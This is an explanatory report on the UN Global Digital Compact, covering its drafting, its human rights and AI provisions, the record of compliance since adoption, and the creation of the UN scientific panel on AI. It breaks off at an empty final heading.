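# The UN Global Digital Compact and Human-Rights-Based AI Governance

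## Where the Compact came from and how states negotiated it, 2020 to 2024

The Global Digital Compact (the Compact) is an agreement among member states of the United Nations (UN) on how to govern digital technology and artificial intelligence (AI). Its five objectives are to close digital divides, to widen access to the digital economy, to keep the online space open, safe and respectful of human rights, to govern data, and to govern AI. The UN General Assembly, which has 193 member states, adopted the Compact on 22 September 2024 as the first annex to a longer document, the Pact for the Future. It adopted the Pact as resolution 79/1, without a vote (United Nations, *The Pact for the Future*, 2024).

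### Legal status and the human rights framework

Under the UN Charter, a General Assembly resolution can recommend action to governments but, unlike a treaty, generally cannot impose legal duties on them. The Assembly's decisions are binding within the UN, where it sets the budget, creates new bodies and appoints their members. The Compact contains both kinds of provision. The promise to refrain from internet shutdowns is a political commitment that no court can enforce as such, while the decision to set up a scientific panel on AI takes effect through the Assembly's own powers. Aishwarya Narayanan, in a 2025 policy brief for the South Centre, an intergovernmental think tank of developing countries, writes that the Pact, and with it the Compact, "at best reflects the aspirations of Member States". Her description fits the promises about governments' conduct better than the clauses that create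 UN bodies.

Adoption by consensus means that no state insisted on a vote. A government that disagrees with some paragraphs can still let the text pass and then put its objections on record. Companies, civil society groups and other organisations may also endorse the Compact, and 315 entities based in 93 countries had done so by the end of 2024, according to the South Centre brief. Their endorsement is voluntary and adds no legal duty.

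Many of the Compact's promises nevertheless refer to law that already binds states. International human rights law consists of treaties and customary rules that oblige states to respect, protect and fulfil human rights. Its two central treaties date from 1966. One covers civil and political rights, such as privacy and free expression, and the other economic, social and cultural rights, such as education and health. A state that has ratified them must comply with them regardless of the Compact.

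Most of these rights can be restricted, but only if the restriction meets four conditions. It must have a basis in clear, public law (legality) and serve a purpose that human rights law accepts, such as public safety (legitimate aim). It must also be the least intrusive measure that would achieve that purpose (necessity), and the harm to the right must not outweigh the gain (proportionality). For example, police might want to run facial recognition on every passer-by in a city to find one suspect. A statute might authorise the system, and catching the suspect is a legitimate aim, but the plan would probably fail on necessity and proportionality.

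Companies do not sign human rights treaties. The main standard for them is the 2011 UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights (the UN Guiding Principles). It says that states must protect people from abuse by companies, companies should respect human rights, and victims need access to a remedy. The UN Guiding Principles ask companies to carry out human rights due diligence, a continuing process of finding, preventing and accounting for their effects on people's rights. They do not bind companies directly, but governments can write their contents into national law.

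"Human-rights-based" governance of AI starts from human rights law. A voluntary code of AI ethics typically lists values such as fairness and transparency and lets its adopters decide what those values require. Human rights law identifies who holds a claim and who owes the duty, provides a test for hard cases, and requires a remedy when the duty-bearer fails. States negotiated, among other things, how much of this structure the Compact would carry over into AI governance.

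### From an anniversary pledge to a first draft

The process began in 2020, when member states marked the UN's 75th anniversary with a pledge to improve digital cooperation. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, built on the pledge in his 2021 report *Our Common Agenda* by proposing a compact to outline "shared principles for an open, free and secure digital future for all". Digital Watch's *Global Digital Compact*, a guide from a site that monitors digital diplomacy, traces the idea back further, to a 2019 report by a UN panel on digital cooperation and the Secretary-General's 2020 roadmap on the same subject.

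In October 2022 the ambassadors of Rwanda and Sweden became co-facilitators, the diplomats who chair the talks and draft the text. They spent most of 2023 on consultation. The Secretary-General's technology envoy took written contributions until 30 April, and the co-facilitators held sessions on eight themes, including human rights online and AI. In May the Secretary-General published a policy brief. According to Digital Watch, he proposed an advisory mechanism on digital human rights, run by the Office of the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights (OHCHR); a high-level advisory body on AI; and a yearly Digital Cooperation Forum to follow up on the Compact. The first draft of the Compact did not include the forum.

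*Why (Not) Talk About Human Rights?* (2025), a preprint on the American Political Science Association's server, analyses 174 documents that informed the Compact. An earlier version lists their writers as governments, companies, civil society groups, academics and the technical community, meaning the people and organisations that keep the internet running. The paper codes the texts for the rights they raise, maps how those rights relate, and applies topic modelling, a statistical method that finds clusters of words that tend to occur together. It finds that many contributors, including the technical community, gave more attention to economic, social and cultural rights than to civil and political ones, but did so implicitly and avoided the term "human rights". For example, a submission that asks for affordable internet connections in schools bears on the right to education without citing it.

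The author had not expected this result, which suggests that a search for the words "human rights" would miss much of what contributors wanted. However, the study is a preprint without peer review, and its central finding depends on judgement about when a text concerns a right it does not name. It also measures what the submissions emphasised, so it cannot show whose submission influenced the Compact or why governments later changed a phrase.

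### The drafts of 2024

Sweden and Zambia, the co-facilitators, led the negotiations proper. Zambia had replaced Rwanda in October 2023. Their ambassadors, Anna Karin Eneström and Chola Milambo, issued a "zero draft" on 1 April 2024 and heard governments' reactions at a first reading on 2 and 3 May. A revised text, Rev.1, came out on 15 May. The International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD, 2024) reported that the co-facilitators planned to go through it section by section on 6 and 7 June and meet again on 20 and 21 June. Rev.2 came out on 26 June.

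On 11 July the co-facilitators circulated Rev.3 under a silence procedure, in which a text is agreed unless a state breaks silence by objecting before a deadline. States broke silence before the deadline of 3 p.m. New York time on 16 July. ECNL's *Civil Society Joint Brief on the UN Global Digital Compact* (2024), which a group of organisations and individuals signed three days later, noted that Rev.3, unlike the earlier revisions, was not yet public. Rev.4 followed, and negotiations continued until the days before the September summit. More than 10 states broke silence on the Compact, according to the Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *Global Digital Compact adopted by UN Member States*, and the South Centre brief records that silence was also broken on the final draft.

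Developed and developing countries repeated old disputes over technology transfer, intellectual property, finance and the right to development. They also disagreed about who should govern. Narayanan reports in the South Centre brief that developed countries pressed for a multi-stakeholder approach, which gives companies, civil society, engineers and academics a part alongside governments, while developing countries preferred a process among governments with the UN at its centre. Developed countries also opposed new UN bodies as duplicative. Member states disagreed over human rights language too, and some opposed phrases such as "multiple and intersecting forms of discrimination" because the UN had no earlier consensus on them.

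### The OHCHR advisory service

States bargained this way over the paragraph proposing an advisory service on digital human rights. The service would give governments, companies and others practical guidance on request. For instance, a ministry drafting a surveillance law could ask OHCHR whether the draft met the test for restricting privacy. Narayanan writes in the South Centre brief that states debated whether the service should exist, what its mandate should be and how it should be funded, and all three changed between April and September.

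| Text | What states say about the service | Funding |
|---|---|---|
| Zero draft, 1 April | They "request" a proposal from the Secretary-General for its establishment | Not specified |
| Rev.1, 15 May | They "support" the Secretary-General's call for it, within OHCHR | Voluntary |
| Rev.2, 26 June | They "take note" of OHCHR's ongoing efforts, including its establishment | Existing resources |
| Rev.3, 11 July | They "acknowledge" OHCHR's ongoing efforts through "an advisory service" | Existing and voluntary |
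| Adopted text, 22 September | They "acknowledge" those efforts, "within existing mandate" | Voluntary |

The advisory service suffered its largest loss in the first revision. Under the zero draft, which Digital Watch reproduces in full, the Secretary-General would have brought a proposal to the General Assembly's 79th session, so states would have had to decide on the service and could have given it a budget. Rev.1, also on Digital Watch, removed that step and left a statement of support. Digital Watch's *Second revision of the Global Digital Compact made available* classed the wording of Rev.2 as lighter again, reasonably, because "take note" in UN usage expresses neither approval nor disapproval. "Acknowledge" is, if anything, slightly warmer. After June, the service lost its formal title, "UN Digital Human Rights Advisory Service", which Rev.3 dropped, and then any claim on OHCHR's existing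 funds. The same civil society brief, in the copy Derechos Digitales published, regretted the weak support for OHCHR.

The final paragraph therefore let OHCHR continue what it was doing if donors would pay for it. According to *Objective 3.2*, the UN's page on the paragraph's implementation, OHCHR planned to pilot advice on a narrow range of topics in 2025 and expand it in 2026, "subject to available resources", but had to prepare fundraising materials first.

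### Changes to the AI provisions

The AI chapter changed in several directions at once. The drafts do not record which government was behind each change, so the reasons for individual edits mostly have to be inferred.

An early edit gave human rights law more weight and weakened the commitment to UNESCO's AI ethics text. In the zero draft, states would "commit to adhere" to the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted in 2021. Rev.1 replaced this with a commitment to manage AI's benefits and risks "in full respect of international law, including international human rights law", and listed the Recommendation among "voluntary instruments". By Rev.2, the Recommendation was one framework that states would take into account.

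The plans for a scientific panel on AI (the Panel) became more modest. The zero draft proposed reports every six months, early warnings where necessary, and help in developing common assessment methods, definitions and taxonomies for AI. Rev.1 kept the work on definitions, dropped the six-monthly schedule and the warnings, and added other emerging technologies to the Panel's subject. Rev.2, the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* (2024), limited the Panel to AI again, provided for annual reports, and removed its role in common methods and definitions. It also changed one of the chapter's general aims for states from promoting "scientific consensus" on AI, the wording in both earlier drafts, to promoting "scientific understanding". A body that promotes understanding can set out the evidence and leave disagreements open, whereas one that seeks consensus has to produce findings its members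 jointly endorse, which governments find harder to dismiss.

States also could not settle who should take part in the yearly talks on AI governance. The zero draft proposed a global dialogue among experts from civil society, universities, industry, the technical community and government AI safety institutes. Digital Watch's *Revised version of Global Digital Compact draft made available* noted that Rev.1 replaced this with an International Contact Group on AI Governance, made up of government experts. Rev.2 returned to an Annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the Dialogue), but described it as a meeting of member states that would draw on other stakeholders' inputs. Rev.3, the United Nations' *GDC Rev 3* (2024), included "governments and all relevant stakeholders" as participants and dropped the word "annual". It also removed a reference to safety standards, leaving states to make their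 approaches compatible by sharing best practices and promoting common understanding. Over the same months, the proposal for a Global Fund for AI was reduced from a target of 100 million US dollars to a request for ideas on financing.

The scope also narrowed. The zero draft used the word "non-military" once in its AI chapter, in a line about safety standards. Rev.2 limited the chapter to non-military AI systems, and Rev.3 extended that limit to the whole Compact. The agreement therefore doesn't cover autonomous weapons and military targeting systems, which raise some of the gravest human rights questions about AI. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation lists the military use of technology among the issues on which states clashed.

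Other passages grew stronger. The zero draft did not mention human oversight. Rev.1 made "effective human oversight" part of a general principle, and Rev.2 added a pledge to promote "transparency, accountability and robust human oversight of AI systems". The zero draft mentioned human rights due diligence only in a request to companies. Rev.1 included it in the safeguards that states promised to establish, and Rev.2 added oversight and remedy mechanisms. Rev.3 listed the stages of a technology's life cycle, from before design through testing, sale and procurement to decommissioning. Because states had promised to uphold human rights law throughout that cycle, the list makes it harder to argue that the promise begins only once a product is in use.

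Rev.2 also introduced a commitment not to restrict the free flow of information and ideas in ways "inconsistent with obligations under international law". With that qualifier, the pledge forbids only what the law already forbids. Its value is political, because critics can cite it against a government that blocks a website. The paragraph on surveillance and encryption shows a similar trade-off. The zero draft called for national laws to be consistent with standards on privacy, free expression, due process and effective recourse. Later drafts called for laws "in compliance with international law", which is firmer wording but names none of those rights.

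### Russia's amendment and the vote of 22 September

The summit opened without an agreed text. Sergey Vershinin, Russia's deputy foreign minister, told the Assembly it had "nothing to adopt today" and asked for a postponement, according to TASS's *UNGA member countries adopt Pact for the Future, despite Russia's objection*. The United Nations' *World Leaders Pledge Bold Action to Protect Present, Future Generations* quotes the Russian representative as saying, "No one is happy with this text".

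Russia then proposed an amendment to the Pact, with Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua, North Korea and Syria among its sponsors. It would have added a paragraph stressing that the UN must not intervene in matters "essentially" within a state's "domestic jurisdiction". The wording comes from Article 2(7) of the UN Charter, so it restated existing law. But governments could have cited it against outside criticism, in a document that commits states to bringing their technology laws into line with human rights law.

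The Republic of the Congo, speaking for the African Group, answered with a no-action motion, a procedural proposal that the Assembly not consider the amendment. The motion passed by 143 votes to 7, with 15 abstentions. Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua, North Korea, Russia, Sudan and Syria voted against it. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation lists China, Cuba, Malaysia, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia and Thailand among the abstainers. *Summit of the Future Highlights* (Mwangi, Bullon-Cassis and Davenport, 2024) presents the figures as a vote on the amendment, but the Assembly never voted on the amendment or the Compact. The tally shows how many governments wanted to end the debate that morning, and it is a poor measure of support for any particular paragraph. The Assembly then adopted the Pact and its annexes by consensus.

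Russia distanced itself from that consensus. TASS quoted Vershinin objecting especially to provisions on disarmament and on the role of non-governmental organisations in OHCHR's work. Africanews' *Russia declines to support UN's Pact for the Future* (2024) reported that he said the next day that Russia had no obligations under provisions of the summit's documents that had not achieved consensus. This changed little in law, since the Compact created no such obligations for anyone, but it affected the text's authority as agreed language, which diplomats reuse in later resolutions. The South Centre brief notes that, within months, other member states also showed discomfort about repeating the Compact's wording in other General Assembly texts.

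China abstained on the motion. Its state broadcaster, CGTN (2024), reported that foreign ministry spokesperson Lin Jian welcomed the Compact on 23 September. He wanted the UN to be the "main channel" for global digital governance. In an October statement, the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs said that no "small circle or small bloc" should monopolise the governance of emerging technologies. Russia had objected to the UN's reach into domestic affairs, while China saw the Compact as a forum where Western governments and their allies would not set the rules alone. The two countries were closer on human rights than their conduct that week suggests. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation observes that both have long tried to loosen the human rights criteria in UN resolutions, and that the Compact's human rights wording became vaguer between the zero draft and adoption.

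## What the adopted text commits states and companies to

Much of the adopted text concerns access and skills, with goals such as connecting every school and hospital to the internet by 2030. Of its five objectives, objective 3, on human rights and the online space, and objective 5, on AI, matter most for human-rights-based governance. The thirteen principles in paragraph 8 apply throughout, and one anchors the Compact in international law, "including international human rights law".

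### How the verbs divide the duties

The opening verb of a clause usually settles who has promised what.

| Wording | Who should act | Example |
|---|---|---|
| "We commit to" | States | Refrain from internet shutdowns (paragraph 29(d)) |
| "We will" | States | Uphold international human rights law throughout a technology's life cycle (paragraph 22) |
| "We call on" | Companies and developers | Provide access to effective remedy (paragraph 25(b)) |
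| "We recognize", "we acknowledge" | Nobody in particular | OHCHR's efforts to run an advisory service (paragraph 24) |

Companies did not take part in adopting the Compact. States could ask things of them but could not make commitments on their behalf, so a company that ignores a "call" in the text does not break a commitment it made.

Most lists of commitments in the Compact begin "We commit, by 2030, to", but the lists on human rights (paragraph 23) and internet governance (paragraph 29) have no date. This makes legal sense, because states already owe these duties and a deadline would imply a grace period. But without a date, reviewers have no milestone for judging whether a government is late.

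### Human rights, shutdowns and surveillance

In paragraph 22, states commit to "respect, protect and promote" human rights in the digital space. Human rights lawyers more often write "respect, protect and fulfil". "Promote" is a weaker commitment than "fulfil", which can require a government to spend money and provide services. The weaker wording does not change anyone's legal position, because the treaties still require states to fulfil rights.

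Paragraph 23(a) commits states to make national laws on digital technology comply with international law, including human rights law. Paragraph 23(b) commits them to safeguards that prevent and address harm to human rights, "including through human rights due diligence and establishing effective oversight and remedy mechanisms". The Friedrich Naumann Foundation reads this as a promise to prevent the kinds of violations AI can cause in hiring, border control and digital surveillance. The wording supports that reading but lets governments decide how to design the safeguards. A state could pass a law requiring companies to carry out due diligence, order its own agencies to do it, or both. The paragraph also does not require the oversight body to be independent of the agency it oversees.

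Paragraph 25 calls on companies to respect human rights, apply due diligence and impact assessments throughout the technology life cycle, be accountable for abuses, and provide remedy in line with the UN Guiding Principles. Paragraph 8(i) lists the stages of that life cycle, which include sale and procurement. A government that buys an AI system from a private supplier therefore cannot treat human rights as the supplier's responsibility alone.

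The clause on internet shutdowns commits states to "refrain from Internet shutdowns and measures that target Internet access", with no exception for emergencies or elections. "Measures that target Internet access" probably includes partial disruption, such as slowing mobile data until video will not load, although the clause does not mention this explicitly. A separate commitment, under the heading of digital trust and safety, is that laws on surveillance and encryption should comply with international law.

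Objective 5 keeps the pledges on human rights law and human oversight of AI that were added during drafting, but adds little to them. Its most concrete decisions, in paragraph 56, set up the Panel and the Dialogue. It has no clause on due diligence or remedy, so anyone who wants to hold a government to those safeguards for AI has to rely on objective 3, which covers all digital and emerging technologies.

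### A welfare agency that uses AI to flag fraud

Suppose a national welfare agency buys an AI system that scores benefit claims for likely fraud. Of the agency's 100,000 claimants, 1,000 are cheating. The system flags 900 of them, but it also flags 5 per cent of the honest claimants, which is 4,950 people. More than five in six of the people it flags are therefore honest.

The agency is part of the state, so states' promises apply to it. Under paragraph 23(a), the law that authorises the system must respect privacy, equality and the right to social security. Under paragraph 23(b), the agency should carry out due diligence. In practice, this means testing the system on local claims before relying on it and checking whether it wrongly flags some groups, such as migrants or single parents, more often than others. Access Now and ECNL's *Joint Recommendations & Resources for the United Nations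 Global Digital Compact* (2024) calls for every such assessment to include meaningful consultation with civil society, which the Compact does not require.

Human oversight, which both paragraph 8(i) and the AI chapter mention, would mean that a caseworker examines the evidence behind each flag and has the time and authority to reject it. If the agency stopped payments automatically, it would cut off more than five honest claimants for every dishonest one. That would probably fail the necessity test, since the agency could keep paying while it checked.

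The vendor is subject only to the requests in paragraph 25, which it has not promised to meet. To meet them, it would assess how its product affects claimants, tell the agency the product's error rates and known weaknesses, fix faults found after the sale, and help remedy any harm it contributed to. The agency can write all of these steps into the contract, and a contract without them would be hard to reconcile with the agency's own duty of due diligence.

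A claimant whom the system wrongly flags could appeal within the agency and then go to a court or tribunal. Depending on the country, she might also complain to an ombudsman, an equality body or a data protection authority. If these fail, she may be able to take the state to a regional human rights court or a UN committee that monitors the treaties, provided the state has accepted that body's power to hear individual complaints. She could pursue the vendor only through a claim under national law or a complaints channel the company had set up.

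She could not bring a complaint under the Compact because it created no body to hear one. OHCHR's advisory service gives guidance on request, the Panel assesses research, and the Dialogue is a meeting. None of them decides cases. Her lawyer could still cite the Compact as evidence of what her government has accepted, while resting the case itself on a treaty or statute.

### Why the Compact does not set rules for AI models

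The duties in this example fall on an agency and a company, and the Compact does not specify how an AI model should answer a question or weigh one right against another. The closest provision, in the part on information integrity, is limited to harms from AI-generated content, such as hate speech and discrimination. In it, states call on companies and developers to counter these harms with measures that include labels, watermarks and safeguards in the training of AI models.

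Human rights law would need considerable adaptation before it could serve as a standard for model behaviour, because its formal duties fall mainly on states. Developers' own rules do not provide that adaptation. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) calls human rights "paramount" and rules out uses such as torture and mass surveillance, but most conflicts between rights are far less extreme. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) does not use the term "human rights", as *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* (Mor, Abend et al.) points out, although it lists overlapping values such as privacy, and its 2023 predecessor cited the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Tests of models are also immature. In *Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs* (Thais, Kennedy et al., 2026), GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 correctly answered between 51 and 58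 per cent of legal questions about the right to water. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (Samway, Takagi et al., 2026) found that eleven models accepted limits on rights more readily in Chinese and Hindi than in English. The most important problem is that there is no agreement on which answers are correct. Annotators for *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (2025) could not agree whether reluctance to have drug addicts as neighbours violates anyone's rights. *UDHRBench* (Raad, Morssy et al., 2026) judged between 10 and 42 per cent of four models' answers to be out of line with the Universal Declaration. One answer it marked down supported detaining a person who had made credible public death threats. Article 9 of the Declaration forbids "arbitrary" detention, and many human rights lawyers would accept detention in such a case if a court supervised it.

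### Criticisms of the text

Civil society groups objected most to uneven references to human rights law. In a July 2024 brief on the third revision, published by ECNL, the signatories asked states to ground every objective in that law. They singled out the surveillance clause, which referred only to "international law" and did not tell states to refrain from mass surveillance. The adopted text kept that wording. In *Global Digital Compact must build a truly collaborative digital future*, the free expression group ARTICLE 19 called the adopted language on surveillance and encryption vague for the same reason.

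Human rights law is part of international law, and paragraph 23(a) already applies it by name to all legislation on digital technology, including surveillance laws, so the legal gap is small. The political gap is wider because officials defending an interception law will quote the specific clause on surveillance, while their critics will have to argue from a general one.

ARTICLE 19 also found "refrain" weaker than the language of earlier UN resolutions that "condemn" shutdowns, and regretted that the clause omits the four-part test of legality, legitimacy, necessity and proportionality. Access Now, a digital rights organisation, had complained that the promise in a late draft came with no consequences. Global Partners Digital, in its *GPD submission to GDC zero draft* (2024), had wanted states to expressly rule out full or partial disruptions. Access Now's complaint is sound, although it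 applies to the entire Compact. The missing test is less clearly a flaw, because including it would let a government claim that its particular shutdown was necessary and proportionate. The promise is absolute as worded, but it gives a court fewer criteria for judging a shutdown.

Governments have long run the internet together with engineers, companies, academics and civil society, and critics also feared that a compact negotiated among states in New York would shift control to the UN. Global Partners Digital warned that departing from established wording could put this multi-stakeholder model at risk. It objected to the phrase "multi-stakeholder cooperation" because governments could read it as something narrower than shared governance. ECNL argued in its brief that the draft was inconsistent because it invited everyone to endorse and implement the Compact but gave non-governmental groups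 no meaningful part in designing its new bodies or following up on it.

The adopted text addresses the first of these concerns better than the second. States recognise that internet governance "must continue to be global and multi-stakeholder in nature". They acknowledge the Internet Governance Forum, an annual UN meeting open to all these groups, as the main place to discuss it, and commit to support the forum. But the text qualifies its promise of "full involvement" with the phrase "in accordance with their respective roles and responsibilities", which lets a government argue that states should make the decisions and everyone else should only advise.

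The text also does little to address market power. In paragraph 8(f), states accept that a fair digital economy means dealing with the dominance of a few technology powers, but on this point they commit only to a fair and open environment for smaller firms. ARTICLE 19 welcomed the references to due diligence but thought the wording on large technology companies could have been stronger.

Defenders value the Compact as a shared minimum. A campaigner interviewed in CIVICUS Lens' *The Global Digital Compact could have been stronger on human rights* criticised the opaque consultation, yet called the emphasis on human rights "a major victory". The text took a position on encryption, internet shutdowns and unlawful surveillance, and it reaffirmed that human rights law applies online. CAIDP's *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* (2025), a yearly ranking of countries, describes the Compact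 as reflecting a global consensus on safeguarding fundamental rights. CAIDP is a US-based policy centre that has itself endorsed the Compact. States did adopt the text by consensus, but Russia's statement afterwards suggests they agreed less on its substance. Still, a campaigner in a country with no AI law and a weak constitution can now quote a text that her government let pass. How much this helps her depends on what governments have done since.

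### Shutdowns and national AI rules since adoption

The promise on internet shutdowns is the easiest to check, because Access Now and a coalition of partner groups count shutdowns every year. Access Now's *When repression meets resistance* reports 289 shutdowns in 2023, 304 in 2024 and 313 in 2025, the first full year after adoption. The 2025 figure covers 52 countries and is the highest on record. Shutdowns also last longer, with 75 still running at the start of 2026, compared with 54 a year earlier. In January 2026, UNESCO warned that governments had already imposed blanket shutdowns in several countries that year (UN Geneva, 2026).

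The small yearly rise is weak evidence of a real increase, because the coalition revises its totals upwards as evidence arrives. TechRadar's *2024 was the worst year on record for internet freedoms* gave the original figures as 296 for 2024 and 283 for 2023. The 2025 count is also certainly too low for Russia, where Access Now lists 20 shutdowns by the authorities but reports signs of hundreds or thousands more. The coalition also counts blocks on individual platforms, which may breach the promise on the free flow of information rather than the one on shutdowns.

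Not every shutdown broke a promise by the party that imposed it. Myanmar's military regime imposed 76 of the 313, and it did not hold the country's UN seat when the General Assembly adopted the Compact. The governments of India, with 65 shutdowns, and Pakistan, with 20, did hold their countries' seats. Nobody can say how many shutdowns there would have been without the Compact, but I see no sign that it has restrained the governments that use them most.

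The broadest evidence on AI comes from the second edition of the *Global Index on Responsible AI* (Adeleke, Adams and colleagues, 2026), which gives 135 countries a score out of 100. The index uses 38 indicators, including human oversight, impact assessments, and access to redress and remedy. Countries lose points if their governments use AI systems that pose unacceptable risks. These criteria overlap closely with paragraph 23(b).

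According to the Global Center on AI Governance's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*, the average score is about 35, with 55 in the richer countries of the Global North and 27 in the Global South. Researchers found evidence that countries with a policy on one of the topics were carrying it out in only 55 per cent of cases. They also found credible evidence that governments had misused AI in 35 countries.

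The weakest area is governments' own use of AI in public services, as in the welfare example. Only 18 per cent of the countries require public bodies to disclose their algorithmic systems. In most of the others, a claimant whose benefits stop may never learn that software flagged her. The right to a remedy in paragraph 23(b) depends on disclosure, because she cannot challenge an assessment she does not know about.

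The index is an imperfect test of the Compact. Its evidence runs from November 2023 to September 2025, so nearly half of the period came before adoption. Its indicators follow the UNESCO Recommendation more closely than the Compact, and the score also reflects background conditions such as the price of mobile devices. The index does show that the average number of topics a Global South country's policies covered rose from 2.5 to 4.7 between the two editions. However, 78 per cent of those policies are non-binding, and governments had begun writing many of them for their own reasons.

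### Companies' endorsements and conduct

The UN set a target of 1,000 voluntary endorsements of the Compact by the end of 2025. The UN's *Follow-up and review action 3* lists the target as still in progress. *The Global Digital Compact*, a late-2025 slide deck from the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, gives a total of more than 600. The UN's public list has about 395 names, and the only date on it is 31 December 2024. According to the list, some endorsements appear late, which may explain part of the difference.

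Most of the endorsers are small firms, charities, universities and individuals. The list also includes a few large technology companies, such as the chip designer Arm, the Japanese IT group NTT Data and the security firm Kaspersky, and well-known civil society groups, such as the Wikimedia Foundation and the Association for Progressive Communications. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon were not on it. The International Chamber of Commerce endorsed the Compact, but a business association's endorsement does not commit its members.

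Although the leading AI developers have not endorsed the Compact, some have made other voluntary pledges. Three days after states adopted the Compact, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon were among about 100 companies that joined the EU's AI Pact, a voluntary scheme to prepare for the EU's AI Act (Kroet, 2024). Joining the Pact had a practical use because the Act was about to bind them, whereas endorsing the Compact does not help a company prepare for any later check by a regulator.

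Companies' conduct matters more than whether they sign, and their record is poor. World Benchmarking Alliance's *Tech sector progress on AI accountability threatens to stall* assessed 200 large technology companies and found that 77 had published principles for AI. Forty-one included respect for human rights in those principles, and 24 explained how they govern AI internally. None showed that it had carried out comprehensive human rights impact assessments of the AI systems it developed, bought or used, as paragraph 25(a) calls for. Microsoft came closest, having commissioned an assessment of the technologies it licenses to law enforcement agencies. The study relied on disclosure, so some companies may have done assessments without disclosing them.

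## The scientific panel on AI, from its design to its first reports

In the Compact, states decided to set up the Panel but left open who would sit on it, who would choose them and what they would produce. Spain and Costa Rica led the negotiations on these points in 2025. Their first outline, the United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), followed consultations with governments in January and February. It proposed that the Panel issue early warnings about fast-changing technologies and start research on gaps in countries' capacity. States had already cut early warnings from the Compact while drafting it, and they cut them again from the plans for the Panel. By June, the Panel's task was to synthesise existing research.

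### Who would choose the scientists

The outline proposed a selection committee for the panel to oversee open nominations. Rev.1 included an Independent Appointment Committee to help with this, according to Global Partners Digital's *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025). Rev.2, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning*, dropped the committee and had the Secretary-General recommend a "closed list" of forty people for the General Assembly to appoint. It also only encouraged candidates to disclose conflicts of interest.

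Global Partners Digital called Rev.2 "a clear regression" that gave states too much control over appointments. It also objected that the draft did not connect the Panel to OHCHR or to UN human rights procedures, such as the regular review in which states examine one another's records. The final resolution did not add those links.

The Group of 77 and China, the UN negotiating bloc of 134 developing countries, rejected the same draft for a different reason. It wanted governments to lead and the new bodies to help developing countries write their own AI policies and laws. In *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Oweke recalls that the bloc asked for a loose link through which governments could guide the Panel's administration, and for more say in nominating experts. Northern states, Oweke writes, "fervently opposed" any channel for government influence. Oweke negotiated for the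 bloc before joining the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, so this is one side's recollection, but it fits the drafts.

The compromise emerged over the summer. Rev.4, dated 17 July, made disclosure of conflicts compulsory, barred UN employees and allowed no more than two members from one employer or institution. It also let governments question the Panel's co-chairs in the Assembly up to twice a year. The final text added a limit of two members per nationality and required "due consideration" for candidates nominated by states. Rev.2 had promised the same consideration to "other nominations", but the final text omitted those words. The developing countries gained more influence over nominations and a forum for comment, but no power to direct the Panel's work.

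The Assembly adopted the resulting text by consensus on 26 August 2025 as resolution 79/325. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, the United States demanded a vote that morning on a different text, about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states, but not on the Panel.

### The Panel's rules

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) sets out the rules for the Panel and the Dialogue in four pages.

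| Subject | Rule for the Panel |
|---|---|
| Members | 40 experts serving in a personal capacity for three years |
| Selection | Open call; the Secretary-General recommends a list; the Assembly appoints |
| Limits | At most two members of one nationality or affiliation; no UN employees |
| Conflicts of interest | Full disclosure at nomination and throughout the term |
| Leadership | Two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country |
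| Output | One "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year, plus thematic briefs |
| Scope | Existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts; nothing military |
| Funding | Existing UN resources and voluntary contributions, which the UN must make public |

"Non-prescriptive" means the Panel can report how often fraud-detection software wrongly flags honest claimants, but it should not tell a welfare ministry to switch the software off. A United Nations University policy brief (2025) argues that scientific bodies keep their credibility when they do not also regulate.

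Donors' contributions must be public, but the resolution does not require anyone to publish the members' disclosures of conflicts of interest. It also does not specify which interests disqualify a candidate.

The Panel is designed differently from the UN's two best-known scientific bodies, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and IPBES, its counterpart for biodiversity. According to Oweke, an IPCC assessment cycle takes six to seven years and an IPBES cycle takes three. In both bodies, governments help set the questions, review the drafts and approve the summary for policymakers, and a plenary of member states decides the rules of procedure. The Panel reports every year, and governments do not approve its text.

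This design suits a fast-moving technology, and the scientists don't have to bargain with diplomats over each sentence. But it leaves less time for outside review, and a government that never approved a finding can more easily disown it. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) had advised the UN to produce reports "with deep involvement from member states" instead, because this gives scientific conclusions political legitimacy.

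### The appointment vote

Guterres said in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* that there were more than 2,600 candidates. The International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies reviewed the candidates, and Guterres proposed forty people on 4 February 2026. The forty came from 37 countries, with two each from China, Germany and the United States.

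Eight days later, the United States asked for a recorded vote, and the Assembly appointed the members by 117 votes to 2, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states did not vote.

The US representative cited sovereignty and called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to focus on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of trying to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. The Panel can only assess research, so the charge of regulation fits it poorly. A government might still worry that the Panel's findings will shape other countries' rules, and many of the Panel's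 supporters hope they will. Guterres told the press that the Panel would let all states take part "on an equal footing" regardless of their technological capacity (AP, 2026).

Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to its Russian member, saying that this person had close links to Russian institutions and managed a leading state-owned bank. The Assembly had to vote on the list as a whole, so Ukraine could not reject that name alone. The Group of 77 (2026) welcomed the list but regretted that there was a vote.

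### How the Panel wrote its first report

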